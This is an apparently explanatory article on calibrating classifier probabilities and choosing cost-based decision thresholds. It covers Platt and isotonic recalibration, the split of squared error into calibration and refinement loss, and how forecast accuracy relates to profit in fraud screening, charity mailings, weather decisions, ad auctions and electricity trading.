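Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency of the outcome never falls as the forecast rises. It sorts the held-out cases by forecast, starts with each outcome as its own estimate, and averages neighbouring estimates wherever they decrease. For example, seven cases with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in order of forecast would get corrected forecasts of 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Of all non-decreasing curves, the result has the lowest squared error on the held-out cases, and also the lowest log loss.

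Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, so it needs more data. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) cites experiments by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana in which isotonic regression overfitted and did worse than Platt scaling when data were scarce. If the held-out set is biased or much smaller than the training set, the corrected probabilities can be worse than the original ones.

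Recalibration corrects only the average risk at each forecast, so it doesn't remove the grouping loss. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* shows how to tell when that loss must be costing money. Of the payments forecast at 30%, 12% are fraudulent. If every payment in this group had a true risk of at least 10%, the variance of their risks could be at most (1 − 0.12)(0.12 − 0.10) = 0.0176. If the variance is estimated at 0.03, some of these payments must have a true risk below 10%, and blocking them all wastes at least $200 × (0.03 − 0.0176) = $2.48 per payment on average, which no threshold on the forecasts can recover.

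### Searching for the cheapest threshold

A developer can also skip the correction, try many cutoffs on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this "thresholding". In the bank's table, blocking from 10% upwards costs $26,100, from 30% upwards $18,900 and from 60% upwards $20,100. The developer would therefore choose 30%, which leads to the same decisions as recalibration. Elkan recommended this search for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, because its probabilities are usually too extreme but it tends to rank cases correctly.

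The two methods give the same cutoff. Raising the cutoff slightly changes the cases just above it from "act" to "don't act". If a share o of those cases are positive, the change removes an average cost of C_FP(1 − o) per case and adds C_FN·o. Raising the cutoff therefore lowers the expected cost as long as o is below c, and the cost is lowest at the forecast where o equals c. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) derives this for a doctor prescribing chemotherapy and calls the share of positives at the cutoff the "implied threshold". Recalibrating the forecasts and then cutting at c selects the same cases.

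The argument depends on the calibration curve never falling. Suppose 12% of the payments forecast at 30% were fraudulent, but only 5% of those forecast at 60%. The bank should then block the payments forecast at 30% and approve those forecast at 60%, which no single cutoff can do. Replacing each forecast with the fraud rate observed at that forecast still works, and *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* proves that no rule based on the forecasts alone has a lower expected cost.

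The search is erratic in small samples because it depends on the few cases near the cutoff. Suppose the held-out set has only 20 frauds. One has a forecast of 0.06, the next highest has 0.12, and eight legitimate payments lie between them. Lowering the cutoff from 0.12 to 0.06 saves $180 by catching one more fraud and costs $160 by flagging the eight legitimate payments, so the search lowers it. With ten legitimate payments in between, the cutoff would stay at 0.12. Platt scaling uses all 20 frauds to fit its curve, so a single payment moves the cutoff less.

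Isotonic regression offers no such protection. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that searching for the best cutoff amounts to recalibrating with isotonic regression and cutting at c. The search therefore differs from Platt scaling in small samples because it can fit any nondecreasing curve, while Platt scaling fits a smooth one. In large samples the smooth curve can do worse if the true calibration curve doesn't have the shape that Platt scaling assumes.

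The search also has to be repeated whenever the costs change, because it finds only one point on the calibration curve, while recalibration estimates the whole curve. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* observes that a decision at a single c needs forecasts calibrated only at c, since cases above or below it can be decided by rank.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares ordinary training with methods that penalise differences between demographic groups or focus on the group with the worst results. The models used US insurance records to predict the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Doctors use this risk to decide who should take statins, and clinical guidelines set thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Some of the specialised methods brought slightly more benefit at these thresholds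 for some groups. The advantage disappeared when Pfohl and colleagues adjusted each threshold using a calibration curve fitted to held-out data, much as in Platt scaling. It had come from better calibration near the threshold, and adjusting the threshold after ordinary training has the same effect.

Their study also shows how to derive a threshold when acting only partly prevents the harm. They estimated that statins cut the risk by 27.5% and assumed that the burden of treatment is the same for everyone. Treatment is worthwhile when 0.275·p times the harm of a heart attack or stroke is at least as large as the burden. A threshold of 7.5% therefore implies that the burden is 0.275 × 0.075, or about 1/48, of that harm.

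Some users want a limit on the error rate as well as a low average cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a cost threshold cannot guarantee such a limit in a finite sample when the probabilities are badly calibrated. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, chooses its threshold from a list fixed before the calibration labels are seen. For each candidate, it computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the images the classifier accepts, and it raises these limits to allow for the number of candidates. If a classifier accepts 100 images without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 3.0% when there is only one candidate threshold and 5.9% when there are 21.

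### Threshold rules and the metrics that match them

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues studied other ways of choosing the threshold. They call any rule that turns costs into a threshold a threshold choice method. For each method, they calculated the average cost over all c, with every c equally likely and misclassification costs of 2c and 2(1 − c).

Two of the methods ignore the costs. A user may fix the threshold, usually at 0.5, or fix the share of cases to flag. With either method, the average cost is the error rate at the resulting threshold.

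Two more methods set the threshold at random, a pessimistic assumption about users who will never learn their costs. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a negative case with a forecast of q becomes a false alarm with probability q, and a false alarm costs 1 on average. The average cost is therefore the absolute error. For a perfectly calibrated model this is twice the squared error, so setting the threshold by the costs instead of at random halves the average cost.

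A user can also flag a random share of cases, from the highest forecast downwards. The average cost then depends on the model only through its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, so it measures ranking and ignores the size of the forecasts. (David Hand's objection to AUC belongs with the question of which cost ratios are likely, in a later section.)

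The remaining three methods use the costs. The user can set the threshold at c, in which case the average cost is the squared error. The user can flag a share 1 − c of all cases, so that someone with c = 0.1, for whom misses are expensive, flags the 90% with the highest forecasts. (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define c as the miss's share of the costs, so in their notation the share flagged is c.) With a base rate of π, the average cost of this method is

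⅓ + π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUC),

which is always ⅙ less than the cost of flagging a random share. Finally, the user can choose the cheapest threshold for each c.

They applied these methods to two models on the same test data, about half of which were positive. Model A, a naive Bayes classifier, had an AUC of 0.791 and a squared error of 0.328. Model B, a decision tree, had an AUC of 0.671 and a squared error of 0.231. So A ranked the cases better, but B's probabilities were more accurate.

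| Threshold choice method | Matching metric | Average cost, model A | Average cost, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Set at c | Squared error | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share 1 − c flagged | AUC | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Cheapest for each c | Refinement loss | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Model B is clearly better with a fixed threshold or a threshold at c. If users flag a share 1 − c instead, model A has a cost of 0.188, which is lower than B's under any of the four methods. A developer who discarded A after comparing the models by squared error would have lost the model that can reach the lower cost.

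The reversal occurred because Model A's forecasts lay roughly between 0.2 and 0.5, although half of the cases were positive. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged almost nothing and was wrong about half the time. A user with c = 0.15 flagged every case and one with c = 0.6 flagged none, so neither benefited from the model's ranking. Flagging a fixed share of cases puts the cutoff inside the range of the forecasts, wherever that range is.

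Flagging a share 1 − c of the cases is a crude remedy because it treats the forecasts as if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even with a perfect ranking and equal classes, its average cost is 1/12, or 0.083. A user with c = 0.1, for example, flags 90% of the cases when only 50% are positive. Recalibration replaces the assumption of an even spread with observed frequencies, and the last row of the table shows the most it could achieve. Those figures are optimistic because the thresholds were chosen on the same data used to measure the costs.

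### Calibration loss and refinement loss

The last row has its own metric because squared error splits into two parts. Among cases with the same forecast q, a share o of which are positive, the average squared error is (q − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging over all forecasts gives

squared error = average of (q − o)² + average of o(1 − o).

The first part is the calibration loss, which recalibration can remove. The second is the refinement loss, which remains after recalibration and depends on how well the model separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones. The refinement loss includes both the grouping loss and the unpredictability of the outcomes. Allan Murphy published the best-known version of this split in 1973.

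Model A's squared error of 0.328 consists of a refinement loss of 0.095 and a calibration loss of 0.233. Model B's squared error of 0.231 consists of a refinement loss of 0.209 and a calibration loss of 0.022. Recalibration can therefore remove most of A's error but little of B's. A developer who intends to recalibrate should compare the models afterwards, on cases not used to fit the correction.

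A small calibration loss can be expensive for a particular user. In the bank's table, the calibration loss is 0.0016 and the refinement loss is 0.0123, so miscalibration makes up about a ninth of the squared error. But it accounts for $7,200 of the $26,100 the bank loses by using the raw forecasts, because 600 payments are on the wrong side of the bank's threshold.

### When each case has its own costs

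Often c varies from case to case. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, studied a charity that asks past donors for another gift by post, at a cost of $0.68 per letter. The charity should write to someone if the probability of a gift times its expected size is more than $0.68, so each person's threshold is $0.68 divided by that expected size. The threshold is 13.6% for an expected size of $5 and 3.4% for $20.

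Calibration matters more when each person has their own threshold than when everyone shares one. A search for the lowest-cost cutoff finds only one point on the calibration curve, but the charity needs the curve at every person's threshold. Ranking people correctly by their probability of giving isn't enough either, since a person who is less likely to give may give more.

The data came from a 1998 data-mining contest, with 95,412 people for training, about 5% of whom had given. A standard decision tree, pruned to maximise accuracy, shrank to a single group and forecast that nobody would give. This was 95% accurate and useless for choosing whom to write to. Without pruning, the tree had many tiny groups with forecasts as extreme as 0 and 1. Zadrozny and Elkan corrected these by pulling each group's frequency towards the base rate:

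corrected forecast = (donors in the group + 200 × 0.05) / (people in the group + 200).

If 3 of 10 people in a group gave, the raw forecast is 30% and the corrected one is 13/210, or 6.2%. For someone with an expected gift of $10, the threshold is 6.8%, so the correction changes the decision. For naive Bayes, the training cases were sorted by score into ten bins of equal size, and the forecast for each bin was its share of donors.

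On the test set, the unpruned tree's squared error was 0.0511 and the corrected tree's was 0.0478. The published figures are twice as high because they sum the error over both classes. Predicting the overall donor rate for everyone would score about 0.048, so by this measure the unpruned tree was worse than no model and the corrected tree was barely better. Individual gifts are so hard to predict that most of the squared error here is noise, and a small difference in it is a poor guide to how much money a mailing will raise.

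The charity doesn't know the size of a future gift either. The training data contain gift sizes only for people who gave, and these people are not typical of everyone on the mailing list. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown* (2001) corrects for this with a method based on the economist James Heckman's work on unrepresentative samples. On the same charity data, this method did better than MetaCost, which relabels the training cases according to the costs and then trains a classifier on the new labels. MetaCost also needs retraining whenever the costs change, as Autor and colleagues note.

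### When only a limited number of cases can be flagged

Some users can act on only a fixed number of cases. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, gives the example of a marketer who can afford to advertise to n people and should pick the n most likely to buy. The threshold is then the nth highest probability. If everyone's costs are the same, only the ranking matters, so Platt scaling or any other correction that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. The user still needs c only to stop early if the remaining cases all have probabilities below it.

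If the costs differ from case to case, the user should rank the cases by how much acting on them is expected to save. That amount is

C_FN·p − C_FP(1 − p) = (C_FP + C_FN)(p − c).

Suppose the bank has time to stop one more payment, and a false alarm costs $20. A $1,000 payment with a 10% risk of fraud has an expected saving of $100 − $18 = $82. A $100 payment with a 50% risk has an expected saving of $50 − $10 = $40. The bank should stop the larger payment, even though it is one-fifth as likely to be fraudulent. This ranking does depend on the size of the probabilities, so calibration matters again.

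### When the base rate changes

Developers often train on a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, even when positives are rare in practice. The forecasts are then right for a population in which half the cases are positive and far too high for the real one. Elkan proved a formula for the correction, which is easiest to state in odds, p/(1 − p). If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ is the base rate where the model will be used,

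new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a payment a 0.70 probability of fraud, but only 2% of real payments are fraudulent. The forecast's odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying them by the real odds of fraud, 0.02/0.98, gives 0.0476, which is a probability of 0.045. A bank with a threshold of c = 0.1 should therefore approve the payment. The bank can get the same result by keeping the raw forecasts and moving the threshold. The odds at 0.1 are 0.111, and dividing them by 0.02/0.98 gives 5.44, so the threshold becomes 0.845.

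The formula works in both directions. Elkan suggests training on balanced data when nobody yet knows the base rate in use. Dropping negative cases, like class weighting, can make the default threshold of 0.5 right for a given c. For c = 0.1, the developer would keep one in nine legitimate payments, but this discards data and requires retraining for every new c.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of fraudulent and legitimate payments have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did in the training data. If fraud has become more common because criminals have found a new method, this assumption fails and the bank needs new data. The formula also applies to true probabilities, so the forecasts first have to be calibrated for the training population.

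In logistic regression, the correction only adds a constant to the log-odds. Harrell recommends this adjustment to the intercept and contrasts it with using classifiers that output only a class. He argues that such a classifier, if trained on a balanced sample, will not apply to a population where one case in a thousand is positive, and that it gives no probability that could be corrected.

### Who should set the threshold

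Harrell argues more broadly that the threshold shouldn't be part of the model at all. A classifier that outputs only "treat" or "don't treat" already has a tradeoff between the two mistakes built in, and so it "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". He would rather be given the probability of rain and decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella. A probability also gives the chance that a decision is wrong, so a doctor who leaves a patient with a 10% risk untreated has a 10% chance of being wrong.

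He adds that many decisions aren't binary. When the probability is in the middle, the best choice may be to run another test or start a drug at a low dose. He accepts ready-made classifications where the answer is nearly certain, as in recognising printed letters.

Harrell's argument is persuasive for a doctor with one patient in the room, but a card payment needs an answer within seconds and nobody is there to give it, so someone has to fix the threshold beforehand. Harrell is still right that the people who bear the costs should choose the cost values, and that the system should store those values separately from the model.

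An automated system can also leave cases with intermediate probabilities to human reviewers. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds from the cost of a manual review, assuming that the probabilities are calibrated and the reviewers make no mistakes. In its example, a review costs 1, a false positive 5 and a miss 20. Leaving a case alone costs 20p on average, which is less than a review when p is below 0.05. Acting automatically costs 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than a review when p is above 0.8. Reviewers see the cases in between. Without reviewers, the single threshold would be 5/25 = 0.2. At that threshold either automatic decision costs 4 on average, so reviews lower the average cost only if each costs less than 4.

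## When does lower squared error mean higher profit?

A developer who cuts squared error from 0.20 to 0.18 cannot tell from the score alone how much money the improvement is worth. For a buyer who meets every price equally often, it raises average profit per offer by exactly 1% of the value of a success. Other businesses have no such exact conversion, and some earn less with the forecasts that have lower squared error.

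### A buyer who faces random prices

Suppose an investor buys unpaid debts. A debt pays v if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise, and sellers ask many different prices. The true probability of repayment is p. The investor forecasts q, and so accepts any price below vq.

A debt bought at price x earns vp − x on average. If q is too high, the investor also buys at prices between vp and vq, and loses x − vp on average on each of those debts. If q is too low, the investor turns down debts that would have earned money. When every price from 0 to v is equally likely, the average profit lost per offer is

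(1/v) ∫_{vp}^{vq} (x − vp) dx = v(q − p)²/2.

If v = $100, p = 0.30 and q = 0.40, the investor pays up to $40 for debts worth $30. One offer in ten has a price between $30 and $40, and the investor loses an average of $5 on those, or $0.50 per offer across all offers.

The cost ratio c is the price x divided by v. Buying a debt that fails loses x, and passing up one that pays forgoes a profit of v − x. These two costs always add up to v, so the result is a case of the mixture theorem.

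Nobody observes p, but the investor can also work out profit from the outcomes. Averaged over all prices, an offer with outcome y earns

(1/v) ∫_0^{vq} (vy − x) dx = v(yq − q²/2) = v[y − (y − q)²]/2,

where the last step uses the fact that y² = y when y is 0 or 1. Averaging over all debts gives

profit per offer = v × (base rate − mean squared error)/2.

If 30% of debts are paid, a model with a squared error of 0.20 earns $5.00 per offer and one with 0.18 earns $6.00. The unavoidable part of the squared error, the average of p(1 − p), cancels when the two models are compared on the same debts. Forecasting the base rate for every debt gives a squared error of 0.21 and a profit of $4.50 per offer. A model with a squared error above 0.30 loses money.

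The formula also assumes that prices carry no extra information about p. If sellers know which borrowers have just lost their jobs and ask less for those debts, the investor buys mostly bad ones, and the real profit is lower than the formula gives.

### A firm that chooses its scale

Some firms decide how much to do instead of whether to accept an offer. Suppose a company sends salespeople door to door in a town of 1,000 households, where each visit has a 30% chance of a sale worth $100. The nearest household costs almost nothing to visit, and each further one costs 10 cents more than the one before, so the last costs $100. The company keeps making visits until the next one would cost as much as the company expects to earn from it.

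With the right forecast the company makes 300 visits, and with a forecast of 40% it makes 400. The extra 100 visits cost $35 each on average and bring in $30, so the company loses $500, or $0.50 per household, which again equals v(q − p)²/2. The formula is the same because each household is like an offer priced at the cost of its visit, and a linearly rising marginal cost makes every price equally common. In general, if the marginal cost of the s-th unit is ks, the total loss is v²(q − p)²/(2k).

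If the company has staff for only 300 visits, any forecast above 30% leads to the same 300 visits, and overestimates cost nothing.

The same form appears in *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026), a model of a market for forecasts. A customer chooses an action a and loses γ(a − θ)², where θ is an unknown quantity such as next month's demand and γ is how much the customer has at stake. A forecast that cuts the expected squared error by z is worth γz to that customer. The paper measures the error after customers have learned how to read the forecast, so a forecast that is always too high by the same amount keeps its full value for a customer who knows to subtract that amount.

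### Paying to avoid a loss

Allan Murphy derived a version for weather forecasts in 1966, and *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) restates the result for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A user can pay C to avoid a loss L that bad weather would otherwise cause. The user should pay when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, so C/L is the cost ratio.

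Suppose that L is the same for all users and that C/L is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the weather stays good, the users with C/L below q have paid for nothing, and the average expense is Lq²/2. If it turns bad, those users have still paid, and the others lose L, which gives Lq²/2 + L(1 − q). Averaged over many days,

expense per day = L × (mean squared error + base rate)/2.

For the farmer protecting a $1,000 crop from frost, the expenses now include the cost of necessary protection. If frost comes on 30% of nights, the farmer spends an average of $250 a night using a model with a squared error of 0.20, and $240 using one with a squared error of 0.18. The farmer would spend $255 knowing only the base rate and $150 with perfect forecasts. The better model therefore saves $15 of a possible $105, or one-seventh. This share equals the Brier skill score, the proportion by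 which a model's squared error is lower than the base rate's, which here is (0.21 − 0.18)/0.21.

The Brier skill score is the users' total saving divided by the total that perfect forecasts would save. Palmer and Richardson describe it as the average value over all users, which is a different quantity. If the base rate is 50% and calibrated forecasts of 25% and 75% are equally common, the Brier skill score is 0.25, but each user gets, on average, 0.15 of the saving that perfect forecasts would give them, because users with very high or very low cost ratios gain nothing.

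They also extend the result from a single event to a quantity such as the amount of rain. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared errors of the forecasts for "more than 1 mm", "more than 2 mm" and every other amount. If perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, they write, a CRPS skill of 0.2 would save €20 billion. This conversion assumes that cost ratios are uniformly distributed.

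### When prices fall in a narrow range

The investor's losses would be very different if debts worth $100 when repaid always sold for between $25 and $35, with every price in that range equally likely.

| True probability | Forecast | Loss per offer, prices $0 to $100 | Loss per offer, prices $25 to $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.32 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | $18.00 | $1.25 |
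| 0.60 | 0.90 | $4.50 | $0 |

Small errors near the usual prices cost more than squared error implies, and large errors elsewhere cost little or nothing. An investor in this market might make more money with a model that is very accurate around 30% and very inaccurate above 50%, even though its squared error is higher.

Real cost ratios for weather also fall in a narrow range. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of the cost-loss ratio (C/L) from several trades: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading aircraft fuel and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. More than 20 mm of rain in a day fell on about 2% of occasions, and forecasts of it had a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Yet the users who benefited most, those with a very low C/L, got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

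The distribution of users' cost-loss ratios (C/L) can affect how many model runs a forecasting centre should pay for. ECMWF estimates probabilities by running its weather model many times from slightly different starting points and counting how often the event occurs. In Richardson's calculations, going beyond about 50 runs added little benefit if C/L was uniformly distributed. For an event with a 1% base rate and users with mostly low C/L, several hundred runs could still help. A centre that chose the number of runs by squared error alone would choose too few for those users.

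### Online ad auctions

These ideas have been tested with real money in online advertising. Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, so the platform has to convert a bid of b per click into a bid for showing the ad. It forecasts the click probability q and bids bq. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The advertiser is therefore in the investor's position, with b in place of v and the highest rival bid in place of the price.

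Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, derive the exact loss in economic value from a wrong forecast. If A is the highest rival bid and g(A) is its probability density, the loss is

∫_{bp}^{bq} (A − bp) g(A) dA.

When g is uniform, the exact loss is proportional to b²(q − p)²/2, so for a given b, minimising it is the same as minimising squared error. But rival bids in real auctions are closer to a log-normal distribution, in which most bids are small and a few are very large. Suppose most rival bids are below $0.02 and an advertiser bids $1 per click. The advertiser wins nearly every auction whether the forecast is 2% or 3%, so the difference hardly affects profit. Squared error and log loss penalise each further step away from the truth more heavily than the last, while under the exact loss the added penalty shrinks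 towards zero.

The exact loss is also asymmetric. If the ad is worth more than the most common rival bid, a small underestimate loses more profit than an equally small overestimate, because it moves the bid towards values where rival bids are more common. The exact loss is still a proper scoring rule, weighted by how common rival bids are at each value.

This calculation measures the total value that the auction creates, not the platform's revenue. Hummel and McAfee show that a loss designed to maximise the platform's revenue can reward dishonest forecasts. The platform would understate the click probabilities of high bidders, who would still win but pay more per click. It would overstate those of low bidders to raise the price that the winner pays. So a lower squared error does not always mean more revenue for the platform, even when rival bids are uniformly distributed.

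### How much the exact loss gained

Hummel and McAfee then measured how much the exact loss helped when the model was misspecified. They simulated ads in 1,000 contexts, with click probabilities that depended on about 100 of 211 features. A standard selection method used a limited sample to choose the model's features, and in the most realistic setting it missed 30 of the relevant ones. They then fitted the model with unlimited data, once with log loss and once with a convex version of the exact loss.

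In that setting, the exact loss raised economic value by 0.013% on average. Even for models with average forecast errors above 100%, the gain never exceeded 0.14%.

They explain the small gains with a rough calculation. If every forecast became 10% more accurate, the winner would change in about 10% of auctions, and the gain in those would be about 5%, for an overall gain of 0.5%. Changing the loss function improves some forecasts by making others worse, so the gain is perhaps a tenth as large.

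Google's AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites, then ran the two kinds of model on live traffic. The model trained on the exact loss changed economic value by 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56% to 0.61%, and revenue by −0.01%. A gain of more than about 0.6% is therefore unlikely, but the trial was too small to distinguish a gain of the simulated size from no gain. Hummel and McAfee estimate that detecting a gain of 0.03% would take over 400 times as much traffic.

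### When the stakes vary from case to case

The formula v(q − p)²/2 weights each squared error by v, the value of a success, but plain squared error weights all cases equally. Suppose an investor is offered 900 debts worth $10 each and 100 worth $1,000 each, at prices spread evenly from zero to the debt's full value. Model A's probabilities are exact for the small debts and off by 0.1 for the large ones. Model B's are the reverse. Model B has nine times the avoidable squared error, 0.009 against 0.001, but it loses an average of $0.045 per offer, while model A loses $0.50.

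The remedy is to weight each squared error by the stakes, and the right weight depends on the range of prices. If the range grows in proportion to v, as it does here, the weight is v. If the range is the same for every case, the weight is v², because doubling v doubles both the width of the band of prices in which the buyer decides wrongly and the average loss within that band.

*Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions* (Chapelle, 2015) tested the v² version at Criteo, a company that buys ad space for its clients. Criteo had run two click models side by side on live traffic. Chapelle calculated the difference in their profits over four days on each of 25 networks of websites, then checked how well it agreed with the difference in various scores computed from the logs.

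| Score | Correlation with profit |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.283 |
| Squared error weighted by v² | 0.441 |
| Profit replayed from the logs | 0.243 |
| Expected utility | 0.608 |

Replaying the logs works badly because they contain only the auctions that Criteo won. A model with higher forecasts would have won all of them again, so the replay never penalises forecasts that are too high. Expected utility fixes this by replacing each recorded rival bid with a distribution of bids around it. As the distribution becomes very wide and flat, expected utility approaches squared error weighted by v².

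The best score on this test explains only part of the difference in profit, which Chapelle attributes to noise in the profits. The figure of 0.608 is also somewhat too high, because Chapelle reports the result for the range width that gave the highest correlation on these same 25 networks.

Criteo went on to weight the log loss in training by the value v of a sale, which could be anything from a song download to a hotel booking. In *Cost-sensitive Learning for Utility Optimization in Online Advertising Auctions*, Vasile, Lefortier and Chapelle (2017) justify this for the case in which rival bids follow a log-normal distribution and lie close to the company's own bid, vq. The density of rival bids at vq is then proportional to 1/(vq), so the slope of the exact loss is proportional to v²(q − y)/(vq) = v(q − y)/q. When q is small, this is approximately v times the slope of log loss.

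In one of their examples, weighted log loss gives a forecast much closer to the most profitable one than log loss does, but it earns no more. Two advertisers have sales rates of 0.1% and 1%, with sales worth 50 and 5, so an ad for either is worth 0.05. Rival bids lie between 0.04 and 0.06, and the model has to use a single forecast for both advertisers. A forecast of 0.1% gives the highest profit, while log loss leads to 0.55% and weighted log loss to 0.18%. At 0.55% and at 0.18%, the first advertiser bids above 0.06 and wins every auction at an average price equal to the ad's worth, and the second bids below 0.04 and wins nothing.

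They used the square root of the value, with a cap, because the full weights made the model overfit the few valuable sales. In a live test with more than a billion ads, the weighted model raised the return on investment by 2%. This is far larger than any gain in the AdSense trial, although the paper gives no confidence interval. One likely reason for the difference is that the AdSense loss ignored each advertiser's own bid, so that nobody could change their forecast by changing their bid. The AdSense trial therefore tested the shape of the loss, but not the effect of weighting errors by the money at stake. The two trials also measured different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

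Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization*, object that all this work treats the rival bids as given. On many platforms the rivals also bid per click and the same model converts their bids, so changing the model changes the converted bids too. The right ad then wins as long as the model ranks the ads correctly by bid times click probability. If the model overstates every click probability by a fifth, the squared error is higher but the right ad still wins.

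They therefore trained on pairs of ads, with a penalty for ranking a less valuable ad above a more valuable one, and kept some ordinary log loss so that the forecasts could still be used as probabilities. On Criteo data, the total value of the winning ads rose from 1.4448 to 1.4660, or 1.5%. Log loss weighted by the bid did poorly in their simulations. But the public data don't include bids or record which ads competed, so Lyu and colleagues generated the bids and treated batches of training data as auctions. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method helps than that the gain is 1.5%.

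### When several forecasts decide together

A battery owner buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is dear, so profit depends on comparing forecasts with one another. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives a small example in which buying and selling costs 4 per megawatt-hour in total. The forecast prices are 7 now and 14 later, a gap of 7, so the battery trades. A correction then lowers the second forecast to 10. The gap is now 3, less than the cost of trading, so the battery stays idle. The correction cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 2 and the profit from 1 to 0. (These figures imply that the real prices were 5 and 10.)

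A price forecast that is too high by the same amount all day hardly changes when the battery should charge and discharge, but errors in the shape of the daily price curve directly reduce profit. Squared error counts both kinds of error in the same way.

*When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) also found, in 24,000 simulations, that profit depended mainly on whether the forecast put the prices in the right order. A simple machine-learning forecast captured 99.2% of the value of perfect foresight. A forecast with much smaller errors captured 99.7%, so the extra accuracy was worth almost nothing to the owner.

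One forecast can be better than no forecast while another with the same squared error is worse. In a simulation of a storage owner's bids, *Price Information Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a forecast with independent random errors is worse than no forecast once its root mean square error exceeds €10 per megawatt-hour. The limit is €20 when errors persist from one interval to the next and grow in volatile hours, as real forecast errors do. A forecast with an error of €15 would therefore be useful if its errors followed this realistic pattern, but worse than no forecast if they were independent.

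Evidence from electricity markets is mixed. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) tested a method that had the lowest root mean square error in nearly every year and market but earned no more than its rivals. Improvements in accuracy and profit seemed uncorrelated in one market and somewhat correlated in two others. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026), a study of battery storage, found lower profits on days with larger errors. But prices are harder to forecast on some days than others, so this doesn't show that a more accurate model would earn more. The same paper cites comparisons between many models that found only modest correlations.

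Profit can also be a misleading measure of forecast quality. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) ranked models by what a popular trading rule would have earned using their forecasts. The rule relies on a forecast price range whose width the user chooses. One family of models earned more per megawatt-hour with narrow ranges and another with wide ones, so which family did better depended on a setting that has little to do with forecast quality.

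### When the decision needs a quantile

The probability of a yes/no outcome fully describes the uncertainty about it. For a quantity such as demand, squared error rewards forecasting the mean, but some decisions depend on a different number.

Suppose a shop buys magazines for $2 and sells them for $10, and unsold copies are worthless. Demand is 50 on 60% of days and 100 on the other 40%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 70. Ordering 70 copies earns $440 a day on average, and ordering 100 earns $500. An extra copy pays for itself if it has at least a 20% chance of selling, so the shop should order the 80th percentile of demand, whatever the mean is. Here that is 100 copies, because the hundredth copy sells on 40% of days.

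Gneiting warns in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2012) that comparing forecasts on a score that doesn't match the task can lead to "grossly misguided inferences". The matching score here is $8 for each copy the shop is short plus $2 for each copy left over.

When a firm can revise its orders, profit can depend on how stable its forecasts are as well as on choosing the right quantile. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a simulated retailer could place orders up to three periods ahead and correct them later. Forecasts that changed less from one update to the next gave higher average profits under both high and low profit margins, unless the retailer waited until the last moment to order. A score that grades each forecast separately does not measure how much forecasts change between updates.

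### Weather decisions that look alike

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared 50-member ensemble forecasts for Europe in 2021 from a conventional ECMWF weather model and from ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. The two models had similar CRPS for temperature and for wind. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated users who chose the action with the lowest expected cost according to each model.

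They recorded what users paid and the "cost gap", the difference between a user's expected and actual costs. The table compares the machine-learning model with the conventional one. For frost and heat, the figures are the largest differences across many combinations of costs and critical temperatures.

| Decision | Cost gap | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting plants from frost, 15 days ahead | 19% smaller to 15% larger | 15% lower to 11% higher |
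| Protecting people from heat, 10 days ahead | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Selling wind power | Little difference | Little difference |

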